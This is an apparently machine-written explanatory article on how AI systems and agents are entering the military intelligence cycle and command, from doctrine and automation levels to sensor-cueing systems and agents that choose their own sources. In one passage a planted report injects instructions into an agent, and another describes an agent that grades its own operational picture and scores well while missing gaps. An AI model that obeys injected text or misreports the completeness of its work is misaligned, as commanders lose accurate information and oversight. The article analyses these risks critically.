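# Human-machine coordination in military command: AI in the intelligence cycle and the shift of autonomy to machines

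## The intelligence cycle, military command and machine autonomy

Human-machine coordination in military command is the division of intelligence and command work between people and computer systems. Armed forces have used computers to store reports and draw maps for decades. AI systems now also do work that analysts and staff officers used to do, such as finding vehicles in satellite pictures, summarising reports and drafting plans. In the United States, much of this work runs on the Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir largely built. Military writers use "human-machine teaming" to describe people and machines depending on each other's work, and "autonomy" to describe how far a system selects and carries out steps without a person deciding each one. A system can have a lot of autonomy in one part of a job and none in the next.

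### One question, five stages

A commander planning to send aircraft past an enemy's air defences might want to know whether a missile unit has moved. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) includes nearly the same question among its examples, about the current location of the adversary's SA-20 battery, a Russian-made long-range anti-aircraft unit.

US forces handle such a question through the intelligence cycle, the standard description of intelligence work as five stages: planning and direction, collection, processing and exploitation, analysis and production, and dissemination and integration. Official lists often add evaluation and feedback, which the U.S. Air Force treats as continuous work rather than a separate stage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Intelligence* (2013) sets out who does what at each stage. A new edition replaced it in 2022,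 but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists the same categories of work for that edition.

Planning and direction turns general concerns into answerable questions. Any section of the staff may propose a question, the intelligence directorate ranks the proposals, and the commander chooses the few that count as priority intelligence requirements. One of these might be the state of the enemy's air defences as a whole, which the staff then break into narrower questions, such as where the SA-20 battery is. Before anyone launches an aircraft, intelligence personnel search the existing databases, which may already contain the answer. If they do not, the personnel raise a collection requirement and state which signs would answer the question, such as empty launch positions or a radar transmitting from a new location. Requests usually exceed the capacity to collect and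 process, so questions outside the priority list wait until time and resources allow.

At the collection stage, a manager assigns the task to a sensor and to the people and equipment that will process its data. Data from one sensor can be used to aim another. For example, a signals receiver takes a bearing on the battery's radar, and the manager then points a camera in that direction. The operations staff control where aircraft fly, so the intelligence staff have to agree on the mission with them.

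Processing and exploitation makes raw data usable. Specialists do a first reading of images, translate documents and decrypt signals. For the missile battery, they compare the intercepted signal's frequency, pulse rate and bandwidth with the known values for particular radars, so that the analyst receives an identification rather than raw measurements. Machines were already doing much of this signal processing in 2013, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other material is harder to process automatically, and captured enemy equipment may need months of study.

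During analysis and production, an analyst works out what the identification means. She files the radar bearing with the new picture and older reports on the battery, and judges the reliability of each source separately from the credibility of what it reports. She compares the result with what she already knows. The battery may have moved for maintenance or to cover a coming attack, or the picture may show a decoy. The Congressional Research Service notes that US doctrine calls for confirmation by several analytical methods to guard against deception.

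In the dissemination and integration stage, intelligence staff send the answer to the people who need it, as a warning to aircrew, a marked-up image, a briefing or a database entry. If intermediate agencies keep passing on the same report, they clog the channels and produce circular reporting, in which one sighting can look like several. Intelligence staff also keep working with the planners who use the answer. Afterwards, the staff assess both how many sorties were flown and images collected and how useful the resulting intelligence was to its user, since the two measures can diverge.

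The stages need not follow a strict order. A request for a picture can go straight to an archive, and a threat warning can reach a pilot while analysts are still working on it. In *Human Machine Teaming*, Jamieson (2024), a retired US Air Force general, complained that units in practice frown on such shortcuts. This is one of several criticisms behind proposals to replace the cycle.

Britain and NATO use a shorter cycle of four steps, namely direction, collection, processing and dissemination. The UK government's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*, a summary of British doctrine, defines processing as converting collected information into intelligence, which includes the analysis that the US cycle lists separately. The full British publication, *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2024), is a companion to NATO's joint doctrine. An American officer who reports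 that software now does the processing may mean that it identifies radars and translates documents, but a British officer would take this to include judging what the enemy intends.

### Command, control and the argument for speed

Intelligence exists to serve a commander's decisions, which military theory divides into command and control. *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) defines command as setting an operation's intent and its starting conditions, which are the roles, limits and available resources. It defines control as keeping the operation within those bounds as the situation changes. It treats a change of intent during the operation as command and every other adjustment as control.

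Heating a room illustrates the difference between command and control. Choosing the temperature is command. Switching the heater on when the room gets too cold is control, and a thermostat can do it because it is a simple decision with a fixed response. Control is harder to automate when the aim is comfort, which no sensor measures. A designer has to combine substitutes such as temperature and humidity, watch for sweating and chattering teeth, or ask the occupants. Much military intent is similarly hard to measure. Software can use a number to follow the order "keep aircraft out of the battery's range", but somebody has to decide what is acceptable when the order is "keep the route open at acceptable risk".

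*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from US Army researchers, places decision-making under command and describes control as monitoring and influencing action through direction, feedback and communication. Software that reroutes aircraft by itself would be exercising control under Alberts and Hayes's definitions, but under the Army researchers' definitions one could argue that it had taken over part of command. Alberts and Hayes's definitions are more useful for describing machines because they leave open who performs each function, so an observer can record that a task has passed to software without first settling whether doctrine allows it.

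The case for speed rests on another model, the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, explains the model. A commander observes that the battery has left its site. He orients by working out that the missiles now cover his planned route. He decides on another route and acts by sending the aircraft along it, which changes the situation and starts the loop again. If he completes the loop faster than his enemy, each enemy response addresses a situation that has already passed, and the enemy falls further behind each time. The advantage comes from speed relative to the opponent, so a commander can gain it by disrupting the enemy's loop as well as by shortening his own.

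The intelligence cycle supplies the observing and much of the orienting. If its five stages took six hours and the battery could pack up and leave in one, the commander would receive a position the battery had already left. Avoiding this delay is the simplest argument for using machines in the cycle. Jamieson proposes that machines help with observing and orienting, because they are better at searching large volumes of data and spotting patterns, while people validate, decide and act in the light of policy, law and the rules of engagement. She reports no measurements to support this proposal.

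The line is not sharp, because orienting already involves judgement. In its 1996 doctrine, the Marine Corps describes three stages: routine procedure turns raw data into processed data, someone works out what the processed data mean to produce knowledge, and judgement turns knowledge into understanding. It called the last stage purely human and beyond any AI of the time. A doctrine this old cannot settle what current systems can do, but it still shows that a machine given the "orient" step takes on interpretation as well as sorting.

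The same doctrine cautions that action must be meaningful as well as rapid, and that a commander with a faster loop may still do better to wait. Enthusiasts for speed tend to leave this out. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the loop follows a single decision-maker, and so omits who has authority to approve what and how headquarters at different levels deal with one another. NATO's version, which divides the work into collecting, deciding and effecting around a connecting function, places the tasks more precisely, but they argue that it has the same omission.

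### Image-recognition models, language models and agents

"AI" in a military announcement can refer to very different kinds of software. An image-recognition model is trained on labelled pictures to mark certain kinds of objects in new ones, usually with a confidence score for each match. Such a model can locate a missile launcher but can't explain why it is there. Testers can check the model fairly directly by comparing its marks with those of people who have studied the same pictures.

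A language model learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. It could condense forty reports on the battery into a page or draft the assessment that goes to the commander. Its prose reads just as smoothly when a fact is wrong, so its errors are harder to notice than those of an image recognition system that draws a box around the wrong truck. Many current language models also accept images, so they differ from image recognition systems more in how they are used than in how they are built.

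An AI agent is software built around such a model that pursues a goal over several steps. According to Richard and colleagues, the software adds memory, tools and a control loop that keeps calling the model until the work is done. Given the question about the battery, an agent might search a database, find that the latest picture is three days old, request a new one, compare it with radar intercepts and pass part of the work to a second agent. Nobody specifies these steps in advance. Each result feeds the next step, so small variations build up and two runs from the same starting point can produce different results. An agent that keeps its memory between sessions may behave differently next week even if its software hasn't changed. Armed forces are already buying such systems. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational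 systems continuously and present commanders with options.

### Four functions that a force can automate separately

Knowing the kind of software still leaves open how much of the job it does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supplied the usual way of describing this. They divide a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Each function can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, independently of the others. Applied to the missile battery, the division looks like this:

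| Function | Mostly by hand | Mostly automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A manager picks the sensor and the time | Software picks the sensor and re-aims it after each result |
| Analysing information | An analyst reads the pictures and compares reports | Models mark the launchers and estimate where the battery is heading |
| Selecting a decision | Planners draw up routes and the commander chooses | Software ranks the routes or settles on one |
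| Carrying it out | Controllers radio the new route to the crews | Software sends the route straight to the aircraft |

A force can therefore automate the first two functions almost completely and still require a person to approve the last. The commander sees a symbol in a new place on the operational picture (the shared display of where forces, threats and civilians are believed to be), reads a recommended route and approves it. Software used this way is a decision-support system because it informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. An official can truthfully say that a human makes the decision without disclosing who chose where the sensors looked, or which faint signals the software discarded as noise.

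Commanders have always relied on other people to filter their information. The Marine Corps observed that all but the most junior commanders receive most of their information second-hand and lose their feel for how uncertain it is, a danger that grows when the display is impressive. It quotes an Israeli general who said of the 1967 war that nothing replaces looking into a subordinate's eyes and listening to his tone of voice. A confidence score is a poor substitute for this contact. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and here the commander inspects a screen instead of questioning an analyst.

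### Who decides, who communicates and who knows

The four functions describe a single task, while Alberts and Hayes compare ways of commanding a whole headquarters along three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights (who decides which matters), the pattern of interaction (who communicates with whom), and the distribution of information (who knows what). Their framework predates AI agents and assumes neither a fixed hierarchy nor permanent roles. By then, computer networks had begun to separate the flow of information from the chain of command.

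Richard and colleagues argue that agents shift all three dimensions at once, often without anyone in the organisation deciding that they should. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains the operational picture for a group of warships and chooses which radars, aircraft and allied networks to query, based on its own estimate of where the gaps are. That choice is a decision right, because it determines what information the commander has to reason with. Where agents pass work among themselves, they also take over exchanges that staff officers used to conduct. When the watch changes, the incoming officers inherit a picture and a history kept by the software, including material that none of them has seen. The scenarios are invented and the argument is based on how agents are built, so it identifies what to look for in a real headquarters but does not establish how often it happens there.

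Officials commonly use two phrases to describe the human role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. If the person does nothing, because she is busy or the link has failed, the aircraft keep their old route in the first arrangement, while the software reroutes them in the second. A supervisor on the loop also needs time to step in, and when work passes from agent to agent, an error appears on the operational picture sooner.

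The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" convey little unless the function is specified. In the missile battery example, an officer could be in the loop for a strike and on the loop for the drones that search for launchers, while no one reviews the pictures in which the software found nothing.

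## Proposals to replace the sequential intelligence cycle

### Why handovers cost time

The intelligence cycle describes kinds of work, but large organisations tend to give each kind its own office. Jamieson argues that US intelligence agencies did this unintentionally. Specialists became expert in a single function, each function acquired its own production schedule, and each office released work only after meeting all its own requirements. She compares the result to a relay race, in which the next runner waits for the baton.

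Suppose each of the five stages needs twenty minutes of work on a report about the missile battery, and the report waits forty minutes at each of the four handovers for a shift to start or a queue to clear. The report then takes 260 minutes, of which 160 are waiting. Software that halved the work in every stage would save 50 minutes, while removing the waits would save 160. The case for redesigning the cycle, rather than giving each office better tools, therefore depends on how much of the real delay is waiting, and Jamieson gives no figures for that.

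Convery (2021), in *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield*, shares her concern about speed but keeps the cycle. Writing for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, he would automate tasks within each stage so that intelligence does not become the "choke point" of a faster chain of command. He warns that quicker collection also gives analysts more to absorb, which in the invented example would lengthen the queue at the analyst's desk. Convery cites the US Army's claim that, in a 2020 trial, AI cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from twenty minutes to twenty seconds, but he points out that this was one engagement in a test. Finding a target and firing at it is also a narrower task than working out what an enemy intends.

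*Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, an opinion piece on the US national security site The Cipher Brief, places the bottleneck in analysis. It argues that the cycle suited a time when information was scarce, and that agencies now struggle to prioritise and interpret what they already hold. If so, removing the handovers before analysis would mostly deliver material sooner to people who cannot yet deal with it.

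### The older objection that nobody works this way

Well before the current AI systems, critics complained that the cycle had never described real practice. Hulnick (2006), who had worked at the CIA, argued in *What's wrong with the Intelligence Cycle* that officials rarely give the guidance that supposedly starts the process, and that collection and analysis run in parallel. In *Intelligence and Military Doctrine*, Davies and Gustafson argue that when users do not say what they need, intelligence managers have to study those users almost as they would study a target. Both are scholars at Brunel University, whose intelligence centre helped to write Britain's 2011 doctrine.

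Hulnick preferred a matrix of three activities (collection, production, and support and services), parts of which happen at the same time. Sources and Methods (2011), a blog about intelligence, objected that the matrix captures more of what agencies do but gives little guidance on how to do it. Sources and Methods also claimed that virtually no knowledgeable practitioner or theorist believes the cycle reflects actual work. It supported this claim with quotations from well-known writers, which are weaker evidence than a survey. The claim still matters when evaluating a redesign, because if experienced staff already telephone one another and skip steps, comparing a new system with the textbook diagram will overstate the time it saves.

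Robert Clark, another former CIA officer, proposed the best-known alternative, the target-centric approach. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Intelligence Analysis* explains that everyone involved, including the user of the intelligence, contributes to one shared picture of the target. For the missile battery, that picture might contain the launchers, the radar, the supply trucks, the roads they can use and the headquarters. A signals specialist would add a new radar bearing directly to the picture, and an air planner could see that nobody had checked the northern road and ask about it.

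*Intelligence Analysis* (Sislin and Marshall, 2017), a review of Clark's book in a CIA journal, describes the process he wanted. Users would be able to ask questions easily and get immediate answers from existing information where possible, and staff would then gather what was missing. The reviewers doubted that this would work in the agencies they knew. They wrote that analysts and users probably lack the time, and that Clark assumes closer relations between them, and more collaboration among agencies, than exist. He also gave little evidence that teamwork produces good intelligence and did not explain how his approach would counter groupthink.

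Software that automatically updates the shared picture would ease the shortage of time, but it could worsen groupthink because everyone would start from the same display. More broadly, Sislin and Marshall found no empirical evidence that any conceptual framework, including the traditional cycle, improves the quality of analysis.

### Jamieson's four functions

Jamieson's 2024 proposal replaces the intelligence cycle's five stages with four functions that run continuously and at the same time. Results can move between them in any direction.

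She calls the first function discovery. Software searches old and new data, including social media, news, commercial and economic data, and classified reports. It starts with publicly available information, which can reveal something unusual at once or prompt a search of secret holdings. People review the results "when needed". A finding that the human-machine team judges critical can go straight to the decision-maker.

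In generation, software collects information and does the basic analysis in one operation. It identifies who, what, when and where, attributes each item to a source and helps expose deepfakes and bots. People concentrate on why, which means judging intent. They also supervise the software and provide the assessments that decisions are based on.

Fusion turns this information into intelligence people can act on. Software does most of the assembly, while people authenticate and verify the result and set priorities. Jamieson expects some of this human work to shrink as the software becomes more accurate, but she would still have people write the rules it uses to validate and rank information. When fusion exposes a gap, the question returns to discovery.

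The last function, insight delivery, distributes the product. At first, people decide who may see it and how to store and retrieve it. As trust in the software grows, Jamieson expects them to focus more on quality control, monitoring who uses which intelligence and for what purpose. Her plan therefore shifts people from checking individual reports to writing rules and monitoring how others use the results.

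Jamieson does not say who sets the threshold for reviewing discoveries "when needed". If software chooses which discoveries people review, they will see the items it scored as doubtful and miss the errors it scored as reliable. She also does not say how accurate fusion must be before people verify less of it, or who would restore the checks if an enemy changed its methods of deception.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

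Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), writing in a personal capacity from the US National Defense University, extend the idea of continuous work to the whole observe-orient-decide-act loop in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*. They argue that in contests over what people believe and how they behave, a staff samples the situation at only a few points in the loop, so public opinion can shift while it is still discussing its last assessment. They would let software sense, orient and execute continuously within intent, parameters and engagement criteria that people set. A human would supervise the whole loop and take direct control when a decision is made. They reject giving software control of the decision because nobody would then be accountable for the use of force.

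Murray and colleagues give software a larger role than Jamieson does. She reserves the "why" for people, whereas they include orientation among the functions that machines execute. They also want people to keep "situational interpretation", but do not explain how this differs from orientation. They support their proposal with a diagram and an argument, but no trial.

*Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, goes further by including action. It describes teams of people and AI that analyse data in real time, design subtle interventions to shape an adversary's behaviour, assess the outcome and adapt. Such a team would judge the success of its own interventions, whereas in the traditional cycle a separate intelligence staff can tell the operators that their plan failed.

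The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* offers the most useful recent idea for preserving review, which is to store analytic reasoning as structured data instead of compressing it into a finished report. Analysis would continue without a publication date, and its accuracy would become measurable. A record on the missile battery might contain the judgement that it moved to cover an attack, the radar bearing behind that judgement, the rival explanation of a decoy and the evidence that would change the analyst's mind. If the bearing later proved false, anyone could find the conclusions that relied on it.

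Officials have so far promised less than these writers propose. ExecutiveBiz, a trade site, reported that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to help with tasks such as drafting and editing but not to "do the thinking" for analysts. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within ten years. The US military's Agent Network is closer to the continuous designs because it scans continuously. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* also proposes shrinking the command staffs that receive the results.

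### What has changed in doctrine

No public US or British doctrine has adopted Jamieson's four functions. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still cited the 2022 edition of US joint intelligence doctrine as the definitive guidance, and described its process as iterative, with every category of activity continuing throughout an operation. US doctrine therefore already allows forces to work on several stages at once, and Jamieson's complaint is about how offices behave in practice.

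Britain has tried hardest to change the model itself. Davies and Gustafson recount that the 1999 doctrine included a warning that the stages would overlap and run concurrently, which the 2003 edition repeated word for word. In 2009 a British intelligence officer was still complaining that the cycle produced a rigid series of steps. In response, the 2011 edition presented the four British steps as "core functions" in a network, each interacting with all the others, with continuous review at the centre. The old sequence became one possible route through the network. The edition also compared cooperating agencies to improvising jazz musicians, to discourage work by rote.

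NATO copied long passages of the British text into its 2016 doctrine but restored the cycle and called the functions "core stages". Davies and Gustafson put this down to the caution of an alliance of 28 members, each with its own habits. They are hardly neutral, since their own centre helped to write the British model, but their account of the successive texts is specific enough to be convincing. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2020) has since replaced the 2016 edition, but it is restricted, so outsiders cannot tell whether it keeps the cycle.

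The fourth edition of the UK government's intelligence doctrine, published in August 2023, again presents the functions as a cycle but states that they take place concurrently. It also describes judgement as "a purely human skill", which is hard to reconcile with any plan for machines to orient. *JDN 1/23*, a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note on surveillance and reconnaissance, examines AI and automation and goes further by naming a problem-centred approach as the preferred future method. This brings it closer to Clark's approach than to the sequential cycle.

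Phythian, in *Introduction*, which opens a book about the cycle, calls its survival a paradox because courses and textbooks relied for decades on a model that was never an accurate guide. Morris, an Australian naval officer, attributes its survival to its simplicity in *What are the shortcomings of the intelligence cycle*. A new officer can learn four or five words in a minute. In Britain, a decade of printed warnings did not stop people from treating the cycle as a procedure, which suggests that better wording alone does little.

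### One request in two designs

Suppose the commander asks again whether the SA-20 battery has moved. In the sequential cycle, the databases hold only an old position, so the request passes from office to office until an analyst assesses a new radar signal and another officer sends out the result.

In the continuous version, software is already monitoring incoming data. It finds a social media picture of military trucks on a road, matches it to a nearby radar signal and moves the battery's symbol on the operational picture. Air planners see the change within minutes. Once the symbol has moved, the analyst starts to work out why the battery relocated.

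| Handover removed | Check that people made there | What remains in the continuous version |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements staff to collection manager | Is the answer already on file, and does the question deserve a sensor? | Software searches the files at once, but nobody reconsiders the priority |
| Collection to processing | Is the picture or signal good enough to use? | Software scores the quality of its own input |
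| Processing to analysis | Could the identified radar be a decoy? | An analyst may ask after the display has changed |
| Analysis to dissemination | Does the wording match the evidence, and who should receive it? | Rules written earlier decide what goes to whom |

Some of these losses are harmless or even welcome. Software can search a database faster than a requirements officer. Convery describes an analyst who swaps two digits when typing a latitude into a database, and each office that copies coordinates by hand adds another chance of that error.

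The decoy is a more serious problem. The enemy could post the picture of the trucks and place a false transmitter beside the road. The picture would prompt the search, the search would find the transmitter, and the two would seem to confirm each other even though one enemy unit arranged both. Planners would then send aircraft through the area that the battery appears to have left. An analyst in the sequential version might also be fooled, but she has to accept somebody else's identification before the route changes, which gives her a chance to doubt it. If the battery really has moved, the sequential version is worse, because its delay leaves aircraft flying towards missiles that a continuous system would have found.

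### Whether a continuous design can keep the checks

The first argument for keeping the stages separate is that this allows independent review by someone who did not form the original hypothesis and so has less reason to protect it. Davies and Gustafson cite a 1989 count of the places where intelligence can fail, which found seventeen in assessment, twelve in collection, four in direction and one in dissemination. Many assessment failures come from habits of mind, such as clinging to a first hypothesis or favouring a vivid report.

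However, separate offices do not guarantee such a review, which requires a second person who has access to the evidence and is free to disagree. A reader who receives only the previous office's conclusion cannot test much of it. Davies and Gustafson themselves point out that people interpret material at every stage, so an error can enter long before the official analyst sees the file. Clark also counts failure to share information among the main causes of intelligence failure, and barriers between offices make that more likely.

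A continuous system could provide an independent check by hiding the first conclusion until a second analyst has recorded her own. The Cipher Brief proposes storing the reasoning, which would give her more to examine than a finished report. Convery describes developers who ran several different algorithms on risky tasks and compared the results, which could catch some errors without another analyst. Two agents built on the same language model would check each other poorly because they could make the same mistake. Human review would also bring back some of the sequential cycle's delay.

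Separate stages also make responsibility clear. When an office releases a report, an inquiry can later ask who identified the radar and who judged that the battery had left. If software revises a picture forty times overnight, there may be no version that anyone endorsed. Murray and colleagues keep a person at the point of decision, so it is clear who authorised the action but not who is responsible for the assessment behind it. A continuous design could save a copy of the picture, its evidence and the software version whenever a commander makes a decision, and require a named intelligence officer to answer for that copy. This would take little time if the officer had followed the picture as it developed, but an officer who first saw it when the commander was ready to act would be taking responsibility for work she had not checked.

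Protecting intelligence from a commander's wishes is harder. A commander who has committed aircraft to a route would like to hear that the route is safe. British doctrine makes one group of staff responsible for stating what the force needs to know, and forbids them to request a particular sensor. Collection managers choose the sensor independently, although a small headquarters may combine the jobs. This division is mainly meant to use scarce equipment efficiently, but it also puts someone between the commander's question and the search for an answer. The protection is limited because both groups serve the same commander.

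In the design of Murray and colleagues, people set the parameters within which software orients. If the commander controls how much evidence counts as proof that the battery has moved, he can raise the requirement until the battery's symbol stays where he wants it, even if nobody lies to him. Clark's shared picture carries a similar risk because the user helps to build it. One remedy is to let the commander choose the questions and the acceptable risk, let intelligence staff control the standard of evidence, and log every change. Software can enforce this division more strictly than separate offices can, provided that the commander cannot order the staff to change the setting.

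Designers then have to choose where to accept delay. Jamieson would send the most critical findings by the fastest route, but mistakes in those findings also do the most harm. In the missile battery example, deleting the old position created the danger, while adding the new one did little damage. Software could therefore mark a suspected new position at once and keep the old one on the display until an analyst confirmed the move. Until then, aircraft would have to avoid both places, leaving the commander with less usable airspace.

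## Setting questions and steering sensors

### From a commander's question to a sensor's task

The quickest way to free airspace around a suspected missile position is to look at the position again, which usually means diverting a sensor from another task. Staff officers make that choice by working down from the commander's priority questions.

A commander's intelligence question is usually too broad to give to a sensor. *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (Cline, Evans and Harrington, 2025), a US Army lessons-learned article, describes how an intelligence staff narrows it. Analysts list indicators, which are signs that the enemy is preparing a particular course of action. From each indicator, specialists write a specific information requirement that states what to look for, where and when. A collection manager then matches each requirement to a sensor. The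 commander approves and ranks the broad questions, but the staff write most of the indicators and requirements that follow from them.

For example, the commander might ask whether enemy air defences will cover the northern route by Thursday. One indicator would be launchers leaving their site at night. The specific requirement might be to find out whether launcher vehicles pass the northern crossroads between midnight and 4 a.m. on Wednesday. A manager can assign that requirement to a radar that detects moving vehicles. If the analysts have picked the wrong crossroads, the radar may miss the launchers even if it works perfectly.

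Each requirement also has a deadline. The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01* (2014), since replaced by a 2021 edition, calls it the latest time information is of value and tells staff to allow time for processing, delivery and the decision. If aircraft take off at 6 a.m., and planners need an hour to change the route and analysts need 40 minutes to process and send a picture, the sensor has to take that picture by 4:20 a.m. Once the decision has been made, the requirement may be worthless. The manual also recommends a mix of collection tasks, partly so that staff do not rely too heavily on one unit or type of sensor.

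British staff similarly gather requests from intelligence, operations and targeting officers and rank them by the commander's priorities, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023). Studying one result may lead to a new request.

Cline and colleagues report that US units often struggle to set the questions that guide intelligence collection. Observers at army training exercises found that staffs developed these questions poorly, seldom updated them, and were confused about which section was responsible for them. Collection teams often had too few people to keep refining the questions during large-scale combat. If software steered sensors using an outdated question, it would direct them to the wrong priority faster than people do.

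### When one sensor redirects another

Staff officers have long used one sensor's detection to aim another, and software can now do this without them. A well-documented example is SAPIENT, which the British Ministry of Defence developed for networks of sensors. *Towards Sensor Modular Autonomy for Persistent Land Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)* (Thomas, Marshall and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version for guarding a site against intruders.

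Each sensor unit processes its own data and sends a short message, for instance that a person is probably climbing at a certain position. A central module combines the messages into tracks and compares them with the zones and threats an operator has marked as important. If a radar detects somebody near a fence, the module can turn a camera towards that point and send the operator an alert with a picture.

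The module compares a very large number of possible sensor assignments and estimates how much each would reduce uncertainty about the threats the operator cares about, so nobody has to write a rule for each one. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with two cameras that watch a main secure area and a less important power building. When a possible intruder appears at the power building, the module points both cameras there. Uncertainty about the secure area then grows, so the module occasionally turns one camera back, but only if it estimates that the switch will reduce overall uncertainty.

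The team demonstrated the system around a fenced compound with two cameras, three thermal imagers, four radars and four laser scanners. In the hardest scene, intruders approached from both sides at once while several sensors were out of action. Thomas and colleagues report that SAPIENT redirected sensors and compensated for the compromised ones without human control. However, they gathered no performance metrics during the demonstration, and they gave the sensors more overlap than a real site would probably have. The demonstration therefore shows that automatic redirection is feasible, but it does not establish how many intruders the system would miss.

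Britain has since made SAPIENT its standard for counter-drone systems, and NATO is adopting it as the basis of its own, according to the UK government's *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*. sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) describes a central module that still directs other sensors after a detection, using high- and low-priority zones that the user defines. In *Security breach averted*, the government claims that the standard enabled Dutch forces to intercept drones at the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025. SAPIENT is also a common message format, so the success may have owed more to shared data than to software steering the sensors.

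In a December 2020 test, the U.S. Air Force flew a U-2 spy plane with an AI program called ARTUµ, which searched for enemy missile launchers while the pilot watched for threatening aircraft. Both needed the same radar. The program had complete control of the radar but no access to certain other aircraft systems, according to The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors*. Will Roper, then the service's acquisition chief, wrote that ARTUµ made the final calls between missile hunting and self-protection "with no pilot override", as quoted in Fortune (2020).

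The missile strike was simulated, so the flight shows that the Air Force could hand over the radar, but not that the program would use it well in combat. Still, the program was already making a choice about risk, because radar time it spent on launchers was unavailable for protecting the pilot, who could not overrule it.

### An agent that chooses its own sources

SAPIENT steers a known set of sensors towards priorities that somebody has entered. An AI agent can itself assess where the operational picture is weak and query any source it can reach, such as shipping records or an allied network. Richard and colleagues point out that more sources can become available after a force has approved the system.

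Using text as a source creates a further weakness, because a false document may influence where an agent looks next, while deceiving a radar only misleads it about what is there. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that language models can mistake instructions hidden in retrieved text for commands. A planted report might include a statement that the northern road needs no further checks, and software that checks only the report's format would accept it.

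The choice of sources limits every later decision. A commander can ask for more caution, but he cannot weigh a launcher that no sensor detected. A blank area on the operational picture might mean that cameras detected nothing there or that none covered it, and he needs to know which. According to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, officials promise to keep people in charge of targeting decisions in the US Agent Network, but that promise does not settle who chooses what the agents scan.

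### Two sites and one drone

A small example shows how much depends on the instruction given to the software. One drone can photograph one of two sites before dark. Analysts estimate a 50 percent chance of a launcher at site A and a 90 percent chance at site B. Software can measure the uncertainty in bits, with one bit equal to the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a probability *p*, the formula is:

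H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The uncertainty is 1 bit at site A and about 0.47 bits at site B, where the analysts are already fairly sure of the answer. If a photograph would settle the question at either site, software set to remove as much uncertainty as possible sends the drone to A.

The formula does not account for what each launcher could hit. If A's launcher threatens a small depot and B's threatens a busy airfield, the commander might weight uncertainty about B three times as heavily. B then scores 1.41 against A's 1, and the drone goes to B. Any weight above about 2.1 would have the same effect.

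This rule is still crude, because a photograph helps the commander only if it could change what he does. He may plan to evacuate each site unless a photograph shows it is empty. A photograph then helps by sparing him a needless evacuation, and the chance of that is 50 percent at A and 10 percent at B. Even if evacuating the airfield at B costs three times as much, the drone should go to A.

Alternatively, he may plan to keep everyone in place unless a photograph shows a launcher, perhaps because an evacuation would stop all flying. The photograph is then useful if it reveals a launcher in time to evacuate. The chance of that is 50 percent at A and 90 percent at B, so B is by far the better choice if an evacuation would prevent three times as much harm at the airfield.

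| What the software compares | Site A | Site B | Where the drone goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty alone | 1.00 | 0.47 | A |
| Uncertainty, with B weighted three times as heavily | 1.00 | 1.41 | B |
| Needless evacuation avoided, with B's costing three times as much | 0.50 | 0.30 | A |
| Harm avoided by a timely evacuation, with three times as much at B | 0.50 | 2.70 | B |

The commander has to set the weights, because they depend on the harm he is willing to risk and on what he plans to do with the answer. An engineer writing the software months earlier does not know the plan or the stakes. The intelligence staff should supply the probabilities separately, so that the commander's fear of a launcher does not raise the estimated probability that one is there.

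In the SAPIENT system that Thomas and colleagues describe, an operator or installer can set the priorities. If nobody sets them at installation, the central module uses a standard configuration. That is reasonable for guarding a fence, but in a military campaign a similar default could determine which troops receive a warning.

No commander could set weights for hundreds of sites by hand, but he could rank broad categories, such as threats to airfields above threats to depots, and let the staff show him which places the software would then neglect. Each weight should also expire, and the U.S. Army's deadline for a requirement can serve as the expiry time. A heavy weight on the northern route, for example, has no purpose once the aircraft have landed.

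### When software judges its own picture

Even well-chosen weights do not help with a gap that the software fails to detect. In the invented warship scenario from Richard and colleagues, the same agent both looks for gaps in the picture and fills them. They call it "the system that grades its own picture". If the agent wrongly treats its information about a strait as complete, it sends no query and the strait does not appear on its list of gaps. An officer who judged the agent by how many listed gaps it closed might give it a perfect score.

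The agent's memory can make such an error last. In another part of the scenario, the agent passes observations and its own inferences to the next watch without marking which is which. It might infer from a lack of reports that the strait is empty. The relieving officer could then assume the strait had been checked, and the agent might stop treating it as a gap.

Richard and colleagues note that an agent may consult different sources whenever the test conditions change, which makes testing harder. As a partial check, the staff could withhold the positions of a few friendly ships from the agent and see whether it finds them, comparing the picture with positions they know independently.

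### How watched places attract more watching

An agent can also neglect a place because it finds more in the places it already watches. Suppose a drone spends six hours a day over an eastern valley and four over a western one. If detections are proportional to hours, the drone will make three in the east for every two in the west. Software that divides the next day's hours in proportion to detections will keep the six-to-four split, even though both valleys have the same number of launchers.

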